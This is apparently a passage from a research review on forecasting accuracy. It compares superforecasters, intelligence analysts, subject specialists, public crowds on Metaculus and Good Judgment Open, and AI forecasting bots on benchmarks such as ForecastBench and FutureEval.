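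The data for the first test came from volunteers on a public website, who chose how many questions to answer. They averaged only about ten each, so Budescu and Chen scored just the 420 people who had answered at least ten. Contribution weights beat both the simple average and weights based on individual accuracy. In a second test, on 13 years of economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank, they found they could average the top contributors and ignore everyone else.

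In *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues applied the method to two seasons of the project's forecasts, including only people who had answered at least 20 questions. The table shows how much lower the Brier score was with contribution weights than with each alternative.

| Season and forecasters | Against the simple average | Against weights based on individual accuracy |
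|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, working alone | 51% to 64% | 36% to 53% |
| 2012–13, teams | 48% to 51% | 27% to 42% |
| 2013–14, working alone | 29% to 38% | 12% to 23% |
| 2013–14, teams | 10% to 11% | 2% to 12% |

Contribution weights performed best in every condition, but the gains were much smaller in the second season, especially in teams, so an organiser cannot count on halving the error.

### How far the elite crowd could shrink

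To find out whether the Superpoll needed all 139 of its members, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated its forecasts using only some of its ten teams. They removed whole teams because teammates had shared information, and the others would still have had what a removed person had told them. The teams competed and had little reason to share information with one another. The researchers could not do the same with the Supermarket because every trader had reacted to prices that the others had set.

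For each number of teams from two to nine, they drew ten random combinations and took the simple average of the forecasts. All ten teams together scored 0.166. With fewer teams, the average score was at worst 0.176, which is 6% higher. The simple average of the sub-elite poll scored 0.228.

Two teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, were still clearly better than the sub-elite poll. All ten pairs the researchers tried also beat 0.203, that poll's score with the full formula. There are 45 possible pairs, so the untested ones may include a few weaker pairs.

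We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the error was shared. If 0.176 was the average for two teams, the formula implies that an unlimited number of equally good teams would have scored about 0.164. The sub-elite poll had hundreds of members, so averaging had presumably removed most of its individual error too. Most of the gap between 0.166 and 0.228 must then come from shared error. In this respect, ACE looks like the first invented example.

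Some of this shared error probably came from outdated forecasts. When many people leave their forecasts unchanged for weeks, they all miss the same developments, and averaging does not remove the error. Superforecasters updated often, which probably kept this problem small, so 25 people with equally good judgement who seldom logged in might have done much worse.

A group also needs more members if each one answers fewer questions. As a rough guide from earlier research, Atanasov and colleagues suggest at least five to ten forecasters for each question. This takes 7 to 14 people if everyone answers 70% of the questions, roughly the superforecasters' rate. It would take 25 to 50 at the rate of the volunteers in Chen's analysis, who answered about 20%.

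The researchers also think that a stricter cutoff of the top 1% could work for an organiser who starts with more than 2,000 people. They expect that relaxing the cutoff to the top 5% would do little harm. The experiment didn't test either cutoff.

A rival ACE team had a similar experience. Robin Hanson writes in his blog post *Wanted* that a few dozen of the thousands of participants in DAGGRE, his team's system, provided most of its value. This does not show that the team would have done better without the others. Evidence from the public platform Metaculus is less favourable to small groups of top forecasters.

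### Comparing groups of equal cost

Twenty elite forecasters and 400 ordinary ones are unlikely to cost the same, so a fair comparison gives both groups the same budget. If each person costs c and the budget is B, the budget pays for B / c people, and the expected error becomes

S + I × c / B.

When shared error is the same in both groups, the group with the lower product of individual error and cost per person is more accurate for the same budget. In the second invented example, elite forecasters have a third of the individual error of ordinary ones, so they are worth hiring only if they cost less than three times as much. If they cost five times as much, the budget for 60 ordinary forecasters would pay for only 12 elite ones, and the ordinary group would have a slightly lower error (0.0110 versus 0.0117).

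In the first example, price hardly matters. Even if each elite forecaster costs ten times as much as an ordinary person, six elite forecasters score 0.013, while 60 ordinary people, who cost the same in total, score 0.017.

The Good Judgment Project did not compare groups of equal cost, but its payments to forecasters allow a rough cost comparison. If everyone qualified for payment in the fourth season, the 139 members of the Superpoll received $350 each as returning forecasters, or about $49,000 in total. The 430 people in the sub-elite poll received at least $250 each, or about $108,000 or more in total. The Superpoll cost less by this measure, but the figures leave out its workshops and travel.

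They also leave out how much work people did. In earlier seasons, ordinary forecasters answered about 20% of the questions, and team members made 1.6 forecasts on each. At those rates, a rough estimate is that forecasters in the sub-elite poll made about 19,000 forecasts in the fourth season. Members of two elite teams would have made at least 11,000, at five forecasts on 70% of the questions, or up to about 21,000 at the second season's rate of 7.8 forecasts per question. The two teams may therefore have won with about the same amount of work, but the forecasters in the full Superpoll probably did far more than the crowd they beat.

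The closest thing to a test of cost is a simulation by Chen and colleagues, which measured cost as the number of questions times the number of people times the price of one forecast. In the simulation, everyone answers some practice questions, then the organiser keeps only part of the group. It used data from trained forecasters who worked alone in 2013–14. The reported savings are consistent with a group of 105 people and 86 questions, or 9,030 forecasts.

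| Plan | Forecasts needed | Saving | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 practice questions, then the top 20 contributors | 3,845 | 57% | 95.29 |
| 40 practice questions, then 15 people at random | 4,890 | 46% | 93.97 |

Keeping the best contributors cost less and produced more accurate forecasts than keeping people at random. The Brier scores were 0.094 and 0.121 respectively, so the first plan had 22% less error. Both plans used contribution weights, but they also differed in the number of practice questions and the number of people kept. The published version, *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016), also reports that the method still works well with fewer people and shorter records.

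Atanasov and colleagues mention that small groups expose confidential information to fewer people, a benefit that does not appear in the scores. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has said that the company stopped one prediction market partly because the most useful questions were so sensitive that anyone who looked at the market would have become an insider under US securities rules.

Most of the effort in using a small elite group goes into finding its members. In the plan that needs fewer forecasts, the practice questions account for 2,625 of the 3,845 forecasts, or 68%. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that an organiser with enough resources should start with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions, then wait six to nine months for the outcomes. That effort makes sense only if the group will answer many questions afterwards. Reducing a group from 105 people to 20 saves 85 forecasts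 on each later question, so if the practice forecasts have no value of their own, it takes about 31 later questions to save as many forecasts as the selection used.

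## Superforecasters against intelligence analysts and subject specialists

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. This claim is based on a comparison with a prediction market that ran inside the US government. The ACE experiments described so far cannot test it because they compared volunteers only with other volunteers.

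### The market inside the intelligence community

IARPA and another office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) in 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market ran on the agencies' classified network and received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Traders used points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, the market had two levels for people with different security clearances, so some traders could use secret information that others could not see.

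During the third season of ACE, 139 of the tournament's 161 questions also appeared on the ICPM. This made it possible to compare the two crowds, although outsiders do not know which questions were shared.

The traders were professionals, but not necessarily specialists in what they were forecasting, because they chose their own questions. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, points out in an online comment that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. Many analysts also didn't take the market seriously. One told Samotin and colleagues that he thought it was for bored people "who did not have an actual job".

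It is also unclear how the market compared with the agencies' ordinary work. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. But those reports mostly express uncertainty in words, so the researchers had other analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. The reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Gavin Leech (posting as technicalities) and Misha Yagudin (2022) note that these readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362.

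The market closed after its funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. In 25 interviews with national security professionals, Samotin and colleagues most often heard that analysts had no career incentive to use such forecasts (60%) and that decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities (56%).

### How the 30% claim spread

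The claim first appeared in a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. He wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. His source was a leak, and he cited no study. The Washington Times (2014) repeated the figure the following April, attributing it to NPR and applying it to the top 1% of forecasters.

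Later accounts traced the claim to an unpublished working paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed ACE, with Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. The paper covers the 139 shared questions, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than 20% had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he probably relied on other data, perhaps from the second season.

The working paper did not test superforecasters separately, but members of the Good Judgment Project described it as if it had. In a 2017 article, Mellers and colleagues cited it as showing that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by roughly 30%. Karvetski's *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a paper from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, puts their lead at "over 30%". Kokotajlo quotes a more careful statement that the project as a whole beat the analysts'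 market by 25% or 30%.

### What the working paper compared

The project's most accurate method, All Surveys Logit, scored 0.15 on the shared questions and the ICPM scored 0.23, a difference of 34.7%. All Surveys Logit weighted and extremized recent forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters in the project's polls. The ICPM forecast used the market price without adjustment.

Leech and Yagudin argue that much of the gap came from this formula. The same paper also compared the ICPM with the project's own prediction market and found them about equally accurate. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the think tank Institute for Progress, Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

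| Project's forecast | How the project combined it | Questions | Result against the ICPM price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Surveys Logit | Weighted and extremized poll | 139 | 34.7% more accurate |
| The project's own market | Market price | Not given, presumably the same 139 | About 10% more accurate, not significant |
| Average forecaster | No weighting or extremizing | Not given, presumably the same 139 | Notably less accurate |

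The 10% figure is plausible. In the third season, the project's market with an automated market maker scored 0.211 over 147 questions, about 8% lower than the ICPM's 0.23. The two sets of questions were not identical, so this is only a rough check.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. If the comparison with the ICPM was about as noisy as the project's own test of two market designs that season, the true difference could range from a slight advantage for the analysts to one of more than 20% for the volunteers.

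A smaller objection to the 34.7% figure is that Goldstein and his co-authors picked All Surveys Logit as the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the winner's accuracy. They replied that several other methods were within 2% of it, so the effect is probably small.

The other objection is that averaging daily Brier scores can reward forecasters for overstating the chance of events that would end a question early. Suppose a question lasts two days and the event can happen only on the first day, with a probability of 20%. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast makes up the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast makes up only half the score. A forecaster who says p on the first day, and correctly says 0% on the second, has an expected score of

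0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p² / 2

on the 0–1 scale. This is lowest when p is 33%, even though the true probability is 20%. The project rewarded people in its polls for their daily Brier scores, so they had a reason to make this adjustment. Market traders did not, because their earnings depended on a different rule. It is not known how many forecasters noticed.

The analysts might have done better in a poll that combined their forecasts with a good formula, since the formula Dana and colleagues used was at least as accurate as market prices. It is fair to criticise the agencies for relying on a market after the project had shown that polls could beat one, but that criticism applies to their method, not their analysts.

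### Good Judgment's reply

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, replied to the review in a forum post. They acknowledged that the company's website had used imprecise language. They confirmed that the 34.7% figure came from a mixture of regular forecasters and superforecasters, and that no data directly compare superforecasters with the ICPM.

They then offered an indirect comparison. In the fourth season, the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference between the Supermarket and All Surveys Logit. They suggested that a market of superforecasters might have had a similar lead over the ICPM to that of All Surveys Logit, which had beaten it by 34.7% a year earlier. This would answer the objection about different methods, because both sides would have used market prices. But the comparison combines results from different seasons and treats the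 lack of a significant difference as a tie.

The fourth-season test of elite and sub-elite volunteers gives another rough estimate. All the superforecasters were in polls during the third season, so the 10% advantage in the market comparison belongs to ordinary volunteers. A year later, the Supermarket's score was 20% lower than the ordinary market's. If both differences had held in the same season, the superforecasters' score would have been

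1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

lower than the analysts'. So the famous figure could be about right, even though the study behind it doesn't show this. The estimate is very uncertain because the 10% it starts from could be zero.

Even if the 28% figure is accurate, it comes from comparing the best 2% of volunteers with analysts of all abilities. The top 2% of the ICPM's 4,300 participants would have been 86 people, about enough for seven teams of 12. Nobody has reported how accurate such a group was. Without that comparison, any lead the superforecasters had could be due to their being selected for accuracy.

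Other factors could also explain any lead. The volunteers were paid to take part. Ruhl adds that people tend to trust secret information more than public information of the same quality, which could have misled analysts in some cases.

Skill at weighing public evidence cannot fully replace classified information, which can still be decisive on particular questions. IFP gives the example of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. US intelligence called the risk "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. Metaculus is open to anyone, so this was not a failure of a selected elite.

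### Generalists against subject specialists

There is less evidence comparing superforecasters with subject specialists who lack secret information than popular accounts suggest. The main comparison in Tetlock's 2005 study was between experts forecasting in their own field and "dilettantes", who were experts forecasting outside theirs. People often cite the study as showing that talented amateurs match experts, but undergraduates did far worse than either group.

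The largest recent test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They could try to persuade one another, so the two groups' forecasts were not fully independent.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

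The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The questions could therefore separate strong forecasters from weak ones. But individual participants failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and such questions leave skilled forecasters little room to stand out. If one person gives an unlikely event a 2% chance and another gives it 5%, their Brier scores differ by only 0.002 on the 0–1 scale when the event doesn't happen.

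Combining forecasts affected accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

### Where both groups went wrong

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

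| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists were less wrong, giving these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But all four questions depended on how quickly AI would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would have done badly on all of them. Adding more superforecasters would not have removed this shared error.

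Both groups expected too much progress on clean technology, but the superforecasters came closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

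In all six cases, superforecasters expected slower progress than specialists did. This helped their accuracy on clean technology and hurt it on AI, so the overall tie between the two groups may partly reflect which subjects the organisers asked about.

The tournament also gives little reason to trust accurate short-term forecasters more on distant questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, so the better forecasters did not share a particular view of those risks.

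There is evidence that selected generalists can match specialists, and a well-combined forecast from volunteers beat a market of analysts who had access to classified information. No published comparison shows that superforecasters have a large lead over specialists when both groups' forecasts are combined in the same way.

An organiser may be able to recruit people who are both subject experts and experienced forecasters. IFP describes a project by the forecasting company Hypermind that tracked experts and experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, but experts who also had forecasting experience did best. In highly technical fields such as research mathematics, people without training may not understand the question, and they can have the same problem when grading an answer.

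## Selected forecasters against the community on public platforms

On public forecasting sites, the best users forecast alongside everyone else, so researchers can test whether a full crowd would do better without its weaker members, which ACE could not do. Nikos Bosse ran this test with data from Metaculus, where he worked at the time. He didn't think his job had influenced the analysis, but acknowledged that he would believe this even if it had.

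### The best few on Metaculus

Metaculus's Community Prediction is the median of users' forecasts on a question, with extra weight on recent ones. Bosse took 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, he ranked the forecasters by the reputation they had earned before it opened and selected the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30. He then recalculated the Community Prediction using only these forecasters, only the remaining ones, and a random group, and compared the average Brier scores.

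The best few never clearly beat the full community. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, they did worse on average.

The selected forecasters had more success against the remaining users. The best five always lost, but the best ten won on questions with few forecasters. Groups of 20 or more won reliably until Bosse excluded all questions with fewer than 200 forecasters. On the 175 questions left, the remaining users did better on average than the selected group, whatever its size.

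The wins on questions with fewer forecasters are less impressive than they sound. On a question with 50 forecasters, the best 30 compete against only the 20 with the worst records. The crowd won on the most popular questions, which are the only ones where a small elite faces a much larger crowd.

Past records were still useful. Random groups did much worse than the best users, and the full community always beat the community without its best users. But removing the users with the lowest reputations made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate, which surprised Bosse. New users started with a reputation of −0.5, so he may have removed newcomers rather than bad forecasters.

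In most comparisons, the Metaculus Prediction was the most accurate forecast. Its formula included all users, gave more weight to those with good records, and extremized the result. Because it also combined the forecasts differently, its success does not show how much the weighting helped.

When Metaculus analysed its questions about artificial intelligence, the formula did better than the Community Prediction only on yes-or-no questions, scoring 0.182 against 0.207 (lower is better for all scores here). On questions about dates and quantities, which need a different scoring rule, the Community Prediction did slightly better, scoring 0.096 against 0.103.

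### What individual users add

In another analysis for Metaculus, Bosse recalculated the Community Prediction, leaving out one user at a time. More than 90% of contributions changed its Brier score by no more than 2%. The average contribution improved the forecast, but the average user made it slightly worse.

Both can be true because some people answer far more questions than others. Suppose one user answers 100 questions and lowers the crowd's Brier score by 0.001 on each, while nine others answer one question each and raise it by 0.002. The average answer lowers the score by about 0.0008, but the average user raises it by 0.0017. On Metaculus, most people who had answered at least 100 questions improved the Community Prediction.

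Users with better Brier scores tended to contribute more to the crowd's forecast, but there were many exceptions. Among users who averaged 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, about as many improved the crowd's forecast as worsened it. A bad forecast can still move the crowd in the right direction. If the crowd says 90% and the best estimate is 70%, someone who says 5% is further from that estimate than the crowd is, but may still improve the crowd's forecast by lowering it.

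### Larger crowds and easier questions

All the forecasts that Bosse compared tended to be more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Bosse suspected that much of this pattern came from differences in how hard the questions were. The scores of the different groups rose and fell together, including a small rise in error at around 500 forecasters, which fits that explanation. Crowd size could also matter, but it doesn't directly explain why the best five users improved too, since there were always five of them. That group may have improved partly because a larger crowd contains a better top five.

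If popular questions are easier, a simple comparison of large and small crowds exaggerates the benefit of a large crowd. Suppose a crowd of 50 would have an error of 0.20 on one question and 0.10 on another, and that adding 250 people would change neither. If the extra people join only on the easier question, the crowd of 300 will appear to have half the error of the crowd of 50.

In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon first compared different questions, using 626 yes-or-no questions a quarter of the way through their lifetimes. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, so going from 8 to 128 forecasters corresponds to a drop of 0.048. But the 95% range for each doubling ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a worsening of 0.002, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

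Dillon then followed the same questions as more people answered them, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. These were the averages for 163 questions:

| Forecasters so far | Brier score of the Community Prediction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.197 |
| 16 | 0.193 |
| 32 | 0.179 |

Most of the improvement came from the first eight forecasters. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from 30. These gains may be overstated, because later forecasters could read more recent news.

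He also checked whether newcomers copied the crowd, which would make them less useful. Copying should have narrowed the range containing the middle half of the forecasts as more people joined, but that range stayed at around 20 percentage points whether a question had 2 forecasters or 32.

Bosse used a different method in *More Is Probably More* (2023), which he posted under the name nikos. For each question that had attracted at least 150 forecasters in the first quarter of its lifetime, he drew 5,000 random groups of a given size and averaged the groups' scores. Every group size faced the same questions, so differences in question difficulty could not explain the results.

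Larger groups were more accurate on average. The gains shrank as groups grew but continued beyond 100 people. Small groups' accuracy varied widely, but this variation fell sharply as groups grew to about 30 people and changed little after that.

Timing still affected the comparison. A random group of five may contain only old forecasts, while a group of 100 almost certainly includes some new ones, so Bosse thought he had slightly overestimated the benefit of more people. But on one question, the latest forecasts had moved in the wrong direction, and larger groups did worse because they were more likely to include them.

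These analyses suggest that the first ten or so forecasters bring the largest gain in accuracy and that additional forecasters bring a smaller one, as the formula for shared error predicts. This applies when the added forecasters are similar to the first ones, but an organiser who advertises a question widely may attract a less skilled crowd.

### Why the best few did worse than in ACE

In ACE, two teams totaling 24 to 28 superforecasters beat a poll of 430 people. Metaculus's best 30 users did not beat large crowds, probably because they were a very different kind of group from the superforecaster teams.

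For one thing, Bosse's selected groups were less exclusive, because he could choose only from people who had answered a given question. If 50 people had answered, the top 2% would be one person, while his best 30 would be more than half the crowd. Even with 600 forecasters, the best 30 are the top 5%, and only 27 questions had that many forecasters.

The ranking also rewarded more than accuracy. Metaculus awarded points on each question, and it notes that users could raise their totals by making more accurate predictions. The reputation score averaged the points each user earned relative to others. Early forecasters usually earned more, so someone who forecast accurately but late could still lose reputation. Ranking users by average Brier score might have produced a different elite.

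Unlike most superforecasters, Metaculus's best users were generally unpaid and did not work in teams. Kokotajlo quotes an estimate that teams of ordinary forecasters in ACE beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%. Bosse warned that his results might not apply to superforecasters or to the forecasters Metaculus pays, because a title, a fee or personal responsibility could make people work harder.

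Old forecasts may have made the biggest difference. Suppose ten excellent forecasters answer a question in January and never return, while a crowd of 200 keeps attracting newcomers. By June, the crowd's forecasts can reflect five months of news that the ten forecasts do not. The Community Prediction gives recent forecasts more weight, but it ranks them by order rather than age, so the newest of the ten would still get the most weight even when it is months old.

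A reader suggested that stale forecasts could explain the whole result, and Bosse replied that they probably explained a sizable part. The reader proposed comparing the groups only at times when many people had recently updated their forecasts. Without such a test, Bosse's results show that a few good forecasters who answer casually cannot replace an active crowd, but not how those forecasters would do if they kept their forecasts up to date.

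The full community also had an advantage because, unlike any crowd in ACE, it included the best users. Those users could beat it only if their forecasts were more accurate alone than when combined with everyone else's. For example, if the best estimate is 60% and the crowd's errors cancel out so that its average is already 60%, replacing the crowd with people who all say between 58% and 62% doesn't improve the forecast.

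### Superforecasters against Good Judgment Open

Karvetski handled the timing problem differently in his 2021 white paper for Good Judgment Inc., which runs a public site called Good Judgment Open and a platform for its superforecasters. He used 108 questions that appeared on both at the same time over six years. They covered elections, economics, COVID-19 and other world events, and stayed open for 214 days on average.

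He compared forecasts only when members of both groups had forecast the same question on the same day, so both groups could draw on roughly the same news. This gave 16,358 question-days (one question on one day). Brier scores are on the 0–2 scale.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Good Judgment Open users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 14,179 |
| Questions answered per person | 25 | fewer than 3 |
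| Forecasts per person on each question | almost 11 | 2.8 |
| Average Brier score of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Average Brier score of combined forecasts | 0.146 | 0.195 |

Superforecasters' individual scores were 35.9% lower than those of the public site's users, but their combined forecasts scored only 25.1% lower than the users' combined forecasts. The gap was smaller because combining forecasts lowered the public group's score by 0.064 and the superforecasters' by only 0.020. For an organiser who plans to use a combined forecast, the advantage is therefore likely to be closer to 25%, similar to the elite poll's 23% advantage in ACE.

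The superforecasters also agreed more closely with one another. When at least two people from each group forecast the same question on the same day, the standard deviation of their forecasts was 4.6 percentage points among superforecasters and 10.2 among the public site's users. The public site's users were overconfident. Outcomes to which they gave a near-zero chance, 0.4% on average, happened 6.5% of the time.

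The comparison of combined forecasts is hard to interpret because Karvetski doesn't say whether they included forecasts from earlier days. He says he used the company's own methods to combine them. The matched question-days contained 53,001 superforecaster forecasts and 92,155 from the public site, or about 3.2 and 5.6 per question-day. If he combined only same-day forecasts, he usually compared about three superforecasters with about six members of the public, although the public crowd had 14,179 members. If he also included earlier forecasts, the old ones may have reduced the public group's accuracy more than the superforecasters', because members of the public updated less often.

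The 16,358 question-days also make the results look more certain than they are, because all the forecasts on one question depend on the same outcome and the study has only 108 outcomes. A long-running question on which both groups were active counts more than a short one.

One of the paper's charts exaggerates how well superforecasters did on hard questions. It sorts the data by the public group's error and shows that superforecasters averaged 1.22 when the public group averaged 2.0, the worst possible score. But the public group's errors on its worst days were partly bad luck, so almost any other group would look better on those days. Sorting by the superforecasters' errors would have favoured the public group.

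Good Judgment Inc sells superforecasters' predictions, so it benefits from showing that they are better than a free crowd's. It also supplied the data and the method for combining forecasts. The white paper is still useful evidence that superforecasters' advantage does not depend entirely on the crowd's forecasts being out of date. It does not separate skill from effort, because professional forecasters probably spent more time on each update than casual visitors did.

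### Metaculus's paid forecasters

Metaculus also has an elite group, its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. It offers their services to organisations, so it too has a commercial interest in their results. Among other work, they have supplied forecasts of respiratory diseases to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

FutureEval, Metaculus's benchmark for AI forecasting, gives a rough comparison between the Pros and the community. In mid-2026, the leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* had two unlabeled scores at the top, 36.00 and 22.38. The best AI model scored 19.54.

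The first score is almost certainly the Pros'. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) says the leaderboard includes both human groups and the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, which matches the gap between 36.00 and 19.54. The second score is then very likely the community's. Metaculus (2026) also expected, when it launched FutureEval in February, that AI would overtake the community more than a year before it overtook the Pros.

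If these labels are right, the Pros led the community by 13.62 points. The scores are based on differences in logarithmic scores, with the AI model GPT-4o set at 0. On Metaculus's usual scale, where 100 points equal a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm, a lead of 13.62 means giving about 15% more probability to what happened, such as 69% instead of 60%. FutureEval's scale is only roughly the same, so the 15% is approximate.

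The Pros and the community may not have answered the same questions. Metaculus calculates each human score from questions that both people and AI models answered. The community's forecasts come from the public platform, while the Pros answer about 100 questions in each tournament for AI systems. Some tournament questions also appear on the platform, but Metaculus does not say how many of the Pros' questions do.

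The leaderboard therefore compares the two groups through the AI models. If the Pros beat a model by 30 points on one set of questions and the community beats the same model by 17 on another, the Pros appear to be 13 points better than the community, even though the two groups may never have answered the same question. This works only if the model is about equally strong on both sets. Metaculus has found that the Pros' lead over AI tends to be larger on numeric and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no questions. If the Pros' set has more of the first two types, the leaderboard may exaggerate their lead over the community.

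It is also unclear whether 36.00 describes a typical Pro or a team's combined forecast. For its separate contests with AI systems, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten Pros. In the January to April 2026 tournament, the Pros had 99 questions, and Metaculus (2026) reports results for each Pro on at least 96. This steady participation avoids one of the main weaknesses of the groups in Bosse's analysis, whose members answered questions whenever they liked.

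A direct comparison would give Pros and the community the same questions and score both on the same days. Metaculus did part of this in a project that began in 2022, by asking participants in a public tournament and a separate group of Pros to forecast 30 measures of human progress from the website Our World in Data. Some of the questions are about dates as far as a century ahead, so their outcomes will not be known for decades.

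## Elite panels as the human standard for AI forecasters

Researchers also use Pros and superforecasters as a standard for AI systems. Like people, AI systems can forecast a future event by giving it a probability, so researchers can score both kinds of forecast the same way once the outcome is known. Whether the AI wins depends heavily on which people it competes with and how the organiser combines their forecasts.

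### Two human panels on one benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that releases new questions every two weeks. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so AI models cannot have learned the answers in training. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of questions. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from templates applied to published statistics. Market questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and two other forecasting sites.

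In July 2024, two groups answered questions from the same set of 200. The first was 500 members of the public, recruited through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for survey participants. They each had an hour to answer 20 questions, and an average of 49 people answered each question. The second was 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question.

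The table compares the Brier score of each group's median forecast with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI model, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
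| Best AI model, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best model was about as accurate as the public, but its error was 27% higher than the superforecasters'. A comparison with the public alone would have suggested that AI had caught up with people in 2024.

Comparing the two medians is also a small test of an elite group against a larger crowd. Eight superforecasters scored 21% lower than 49 members of the public, a gap similar to the elite advantage in ACE. The superforecasters had much more time and could talk to one another, so skill doesn't explain all of the difference.

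### Pro teams against bot teams

Metaculus runs contests in which Pros and AI bots answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten Pros forecast 99 of these, drawn at random from each week's batch. The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

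Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and put the top ten in a team. A bot therefore could not earn its place through lucky forecasts on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question was

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 60% and the bots 50%, the bots scored −18.

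| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, estimated from the p-value |

The Pros clearly won three of the first four contests. A score of −20 means the bot team typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened, such as 49% when the Pros gave 60%. Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the contest with that score. The four results show no clear trend, and the true gap could have been 15 points throughout, since −15 lies within all four ranges.

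By early 2026, the gap had almost disappeared. The change of nearly 19 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the questions were different. The two teams' forecasts had probably also become more alike, since the ranges imply that the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to 18.

The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions in that contest, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap the following season (p = 0.935). Neither result proves that the teams were equally good. The estimate for early 2026 is consistent with the Pros giving about 5% more probability than the bots to what happened, or with the bots giving about 2% more than the Pros.

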